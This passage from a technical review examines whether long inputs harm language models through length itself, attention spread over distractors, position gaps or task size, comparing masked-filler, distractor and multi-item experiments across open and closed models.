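| ProLong | 8 billion | 40 billion, after Llama 3 8B's own | 524,288 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 131,072 |

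ProLong is the closest to normal practice, since it starts from a fully pretrained model. The experiment furthest from it is by Uzunoglu and colleagues, who pretrained a 750-million-parameter model on four passes over 2.5 billion tokens of books. A model trained this way has little knowledge to lose, and they say the peak may shift with more data and larger models.

When developers pretrain a model on short sequences and extend its context late in training, the position settings and architecture seem to limit effective length before the amount of long-context training does. In ProLong's tests, the wrong RoPE base lowered scores by 25 points, and OlmPool's worst design scored 26 points below its best. Training on fifty times as many long-context tokens didn't close the gap between designs.

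The designs that people use, however, differ by less than the full range in OlmPool. At 32,000 tokens, the Llama 3 design scored 52.4, the Qwen 3 design 46.9, and the Olmo 3 design between 42.8 and 47.5, depending on starting values and numerical precision. The Llama 3 design's lead of five to ten points is still larger than the gain from most changes to the data.

Once those choices are sound, more training improves results slowly. ProLong's average on the six HELMET task types was 55.0 after 5 billion tokens and 57.7 after 25 billion, the last 5 billion of them in longer sequences. Changing the source of the long text can shift scores by up to four points on the same scale. The short text mixed in mostly determines how much the model forgets.

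These results are hard to apply to DeepSeek-V4. Its layers skip most distant tokens, which OlmPool's results suggest is a disadvantage, but it seems to have trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens or more for nearly its whole run. The OlmPool models had to adapt to long sequences in the last 7% of training. A design that adapts badly might do well if it never had to adapt. Testing that would require pretraining the same designs on 64,000-token sequences from early on.

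The tests also use inputs much shorter than current context windows. OlmPool tested its models on up to 64,000 tokens, and ProLong's comparison with Llama 3.1 8B stops at 128,000. At a million tokens, pairs of distant tokens are much rarer in training and there are far more competing tokens, so budget and data could matter more than they do at 64,000.

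## Experiments that separate length from content

Longer inputs usually bring more distractors and extra work, so the training experiments don't show whether the harm comes from length itself or from these other factors. Researchers can separate the effects in a trained model by keeping the question and the evidence the same and changing only the surrounding text.

### Four versions of one prompt

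In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asked for the river's code at the end. Each prompt came in four versions:

| Version | Text around the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | None |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns |
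| Masked | Filler that the model can't attend to but that still counts towards position numbers |

The last three versions have the same length and place the evidence at the same depth. Comparing the short version with the neutral one shows how much length hurts performance, and comparing the neutral version with the competing one shows how much the competing content hurts it at that length. In the masked version, the model can attend to almost nothing except the evidence and the question, but RoPE places them thousands of positions apart. This version looks like the purest test of distance, and the dispute about length depends largely on whether it is.

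### Filler the model can't see

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used masking to argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length by itself harms performance. They tested models on exam questions, school mathematics, small programming tasks and adding three of 50 listed variables. They put the facts of each problem at the start and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

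When essays filled the context to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts of 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, yet its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. The paper's title refers to this recital as "perfect retrieval". The researchers asked for it separately from the problem solving, so it shows that the model can copy the facts on request, which is easier than using them to solve a problem.

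They then masked the filler. The table gives scores in percent without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Every score fell by at least 7.9 points. Attention spread over more tokens can't be the cause, because the model had no extra tokens to attend to. Limited training at long distances explains only part of the drop, since Llama lost 11.3 points on exam questions with just 3,750 masked tokens, a distance that was common in its training. But its training never included a gap within the text, because the current document is continuous even when a document mask is used.

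Du and colleagues also replaced the essays with blank space, and the two models still lost at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens. When the evidence was next to the question and the blank space came before both, the models lost up to 20 points. The padding didn't change the distance between evidence and question, so this result is evidence against rare practice as the cause. Closed models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and gained 6.2 on school mathematics.

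Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant facts first and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7. Without filler, the score also rose, from 70.6 to 76.2, so a few points of the gain probably have nothing to do with length.

### The same filler, left visible

Liu's reply covers five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The longest tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows that model's accuracy and the typical probability it assigned to the right code at 32,000 tokens, as a share of the probability it assigned in the short version.

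| Version | Accuracy | Probability of the right code, relative to short |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens | 99.6% |
| Masked | 48–54% at 32,000 tokens | 30% |
| Competing | 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.9% |

Masking the filler lowered the score by 46 points when the filler was random numbers, but leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it. The drop therefore came from masking rather than length. Liu attributes it to the gap that masking leaves in the positions, which seems right.

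Three of the other four models also handled neutral filler well in tests of up to 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens. Neutral filler therefore barely affects retrieval for most of these models at the lengths tested, but the evidence from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The original masking result is real, in the sense that other people can get it. Liu repeated the exam-question test on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The comparison with visible filler is much thinner on this task. It consists of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 4,096 tokens:

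| Filler | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space, visible | 36.0% |

Blank space hurt performance by far the most, so it is a bad stand-in for neutral filler, and Du and colleagues' results with it are weaker evidence about length than they look. Nobody in this exchange tested exam questions with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. Essays did hurt performance at 30,000 tokens, but the model may have taken a question that followed them as a question about the essays, so it is still unclear whether length alone harms reasoning.

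### Contradictions among the competing sentences

The fall to between 11% and 21% in Liu's paper needs careful interpretation. The competing sentences give codes to nouns at random, so some of them give the river a second code. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one such sentence, and prompts of about 32,000 tokens contained 50 on average. Nothing in the text marks one code as the right one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

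If a model gave every candidate code equal probability, the correct code would get 1/2 with one competing code, 1/3 with two, and so on. The next table compares these values with the probabilities Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the correct code at 2,048 tokens, calculated from its average loss.

| Rival codes | Even split | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 7% |
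| 5 | 17% | 4% |

The model scored worse than if it had given each code equal probability. That doesn't prove it had lost access to the evidence, because a model that confidently picks one code each time will be badly wrong on most prompts, and this way of averaging penalizes confident errors heavily.

Distractors in the usual sense, sentences of the same form about another noun, did little harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with no rival code. Accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, and the number of distractors accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. Their effect in longer prompts is unknown because every longer prompt also contained a contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that contradictions are harmful, but it is much less informative about text that only resembles the evidence.

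### Measuring attention on the evidence

For each model, Liu also picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short version, then measured how much attention they gave it in the other versions. The evidence got 51% to 77% of these heads' attention in the short version, depending on the model, and 17% to 31% when it was among competing sentences.

Over 126,473 trials, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Most trials used 512 to 2,048 tokens, a narrow range that limits how much variance length could explain. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention on the evidence still explained 32% and length 2%. That model performed well until attention on the evidence fell to about 35%, then its loss rose quickly.

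This supports the thinning argument, with competitors causing the damage and neutral tokens having little effect. But rival codes both take attention and make the question unanswerable, and in prompts without them, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the losses, which were small. Liu also only observed attention. Showing that it causes the failures would require changing it directly and measuring the effect on the answers.

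*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter prompts, putting irrelevant sentences in front of simple questions for five older open models. Adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which would cut its odds to about a third if the other words' scores stayed the same. The added sentence is only three words, so its length can't explain the drop.

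They traced part of the damage to a small set of attention heads. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads moved some of their attention from the question to the new words and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. This is a small-scale version of the attention thinning that thousands of neutral words should cause in theory, produced here by a handful of irrelevant ones.

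### Ordinary passages at a fixed length

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used Wikipedia passages, which compete less artificially than rival codes for a river. Every prompt had 128,000 tokens and one passage with the answer. They filled the rest with varying proportions of distractors, meaning passages on the same topic that lacked the answer, and weaker filler.

Accuracy fell steeply over the first 10% of distractors and then only slightly. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, that first tenth caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. At this length a tenth is about a hundred passages, many more than the "single drop" in the paper's title suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads that find evidence gave a distractor token about 340 times the weight of a token of repeated filler. Once a tenth of the filler consists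 of distractors, they take about 97% of the attention that goes to filler, so adding more changes little.

The evidence so far favours thinning, but the same paper also contains the best evidence against it as the full explanation. Gao and colleagues tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts that they shortened from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens in two ways. One series started with 80% distractors and removed only distractors. The other started with 20% distractors and removed only random passages, so the same 26,000 or so tokens of distractors remained throughout. As the prompts shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series.

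If distractors outweighed everything else, removing random passages should have had almost no effect. Random passages probably compete more strongly than the repeated sentence behind the figure of 340, which would explain some of the gain. The shorter distance between answer and question could also have contributed. The passages were in random order, so that distance averaged about 65,000 tokens in the longest prompts and 13,000 in the shortest. If models struggle with long distances because they rarely train on them, shortening the distance should help, particularly in Qwen2.5-7B, which needs rescaled positions beyond 32,000 tokens.

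In a second experiment, the researchers shortened the prompt while keeping the percentage of distractors constant. Shorter prompts gave better results at every percentage, which they attribute to length. But halving the prompt at a fixed percentage also halves the number of distractors, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, ran a similar comparison on prompts of only about 1,500 tokens. Each prompt had 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the closest matches a keyword search could find. The easier version replaced 15 of those with poor matches from the same collection.

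| Model | Answer passage alone | 19 close matches | 4 close, 15 poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The swap recovered about a fifth of the loss for Phi-2 and less for Qwen2.5, whose gain on this strict measure could be due to chance. Looser scoring showed clearer gains for both models. With longer passages, Qwen2.5's gain on the strict measure disappeared. Either most of the damage came from having 19 other passages of any kind, or the four remaining close matches were enough to cause it, as the steep first tenth in the larger study would suggest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a version with no close matches would have helped.

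### Many items in one prompt

Each of these tasks needs one piece of evidence, but many real requests, such as counting the positive reviews in a list, depend on every item. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on eight such tasks, including judging reviews, identifying languages and doing sums, with between 2 and 2,000 items at once. It used only items that every model had got right when given the item alone, and the answer was a total over the whole list.

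The success rate fell slightly between 20 and 100 items, fell noticeably above 200, and was below 20% for every model at 2,000. The researchers then added neutral filler to each item, which raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens, but the success rate stayed about the same for a given number of items. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for total length. Longer lists are also longer texts, so much of the correlation with length comes from the number of items. With the number of items fixed, the correlation between length and success was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

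Some of the collapse comes from small errors building up, as in Paulsen's sums. A model with 99.9% accuracy per item would get every item right in only 14% of lists of 2,000. But this can't explain the whole collapse. When Chen and colleagues also asked for the individual answers, the failed runs of Grok 4 Fast had 117 wrong items on average, which looks more like the model stopped working through the list item by item than like an occasional slip. This failure resembles that of the agents whose success fell more with the number of dependent steps than with the size of their record.

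The filler test covered only open models and cheaper closed ones, leaving out GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because of cost. The filler also repeated the same few sentences, which a model can presumably learn to skip, so the result is weak evidence about long items full of real text.

### Newer models and longer inputs

The open models above are mostly small and old. Three studies of recent closed models varied the amount of surrounding text, and together they suggest that length has a smaller effect.

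*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shortens two existing tests by removing up to three quarters of the text while keeping everything needed for the answer. In BABILong, short statements about who went where are hidden in the text of old books. In GraphWalks, the removed lines are links of the same form as the useful ones. Both tests are scored out of 100.

| Model | BABILong, all text | BABILong, a quarter | GraphWalks, all text | GraphWalks, a quarter |
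|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 |

Only the first two gains on BABILong were statistically significant. Arjmandi attributes the flat results of the two stronger models to a lack of room to improve. This fits GPT-5.5 on BABILong, but Opus 4.7 was wrong more than a quarter of the time there, and all four models had plenty of room to improve on GraphWalks. Their remaining errors probably came from the task itself, since the median input was only about 7,000 tokens for BABILong and 68,000 for GraphWalks.

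*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested models on texts of up to 922,000 tokens. The models read the reference lists of recent scientific papers and answered questions such as whether a chain of citations connects two papers. As the text grew from 200,000 tokens to 922,000, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. But with at most 100 questions per setting, the margin of error on an 11-point drop is about 13 points, so Gemini's decline may well be real. Luna's scores were already low, which left little room for a decline. The kind of filler made no reliable difference, even when it consisted of other citation networks in the same format. Accuracy did drop when the question required more work. When asked how many papers could be reached by following citations, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 79% to 25%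 as the network grew from 100 papers to 250.

The largest increase in context length is in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to rule out long contexts as the reason agents get worse when they keep rewriting their own notes. They padded a set of puzzles, in which the model must work out a rule from examples, with hundreds or thousands of other puzzles. In three of the comparisons the padding included solutions, which could help the model.

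| Model | Padding | Shorter input | Longer input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No solutions | 98,844 | 790,535 | 44.2 → 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | No solutions | 98,844 | 790,535 | 28.2 → 24.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Solutions | 250,625 | 733,137 | 61.0 → 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solutions | 250,625 | 733,137 | 43.4 → 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Solutions | 250,625 | 733,137 | 87.6 → 86.0 |

GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 points while its input grew eightfold, but with ten runs at each length, that could be chance. Each of the other four drops could be too. But all five rows went down, which would be unlikely without a real decline if the rows were independent, so the best guess is a small decline of two or three points.

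This comparison lacks an unpadded version, which is a serious gap. Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5.4 without any memory scored 38.6 on these puzzles, about ten points above its score with 98,844 tokens of padding. The settings may differ between the two experiments. If they don't, most of the harm happened before the input reached 98,844 tokens, and a test that starts at that length would miss it. The padding also consisted of puzzles like the one in question, so one would expect an early loss followed by a plateau, based on the Wikipedia experiment.

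### Which explanation fits which models

| Result | Models | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Masked filler lowers scores | Open, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Unfamiliar gaps in position |
| Visible neutral filler is nearly free in retrieval | Open, 0.5 to 3 billion | Thinning, if neutral tokens score far below the evidence |
| The first tenth of distractors does most of the harm | Open, 7 to 80 billion | Thinning |
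| Removing random passages helps while distractors stay | Open, 7 and 8 billion | Rare practice at long distances, perhaps with some thinning |
| More items hurt, longer items don't | Twelve open and cheaper closed models | Amount of work |
| Little change from 99,000 to 790,000 tokens | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | A small effect of length at most, over that range |

For open models of up to 8 billion parameters, both main arguments have support, but the evidence for attention thinning is stronger. That evidence comes from retrieval and question answering, and the visible-filler test of reasoning stops at 4,096 tokens. For recent closed models, adding steps or items to a task hurts performance much more clearly than adding tokens around them. Nobody outside the labs can measure attention inside those models, so the case for thinning there depends on how they respond to distractors. The two studies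 that tested this at long context lengths found little response.
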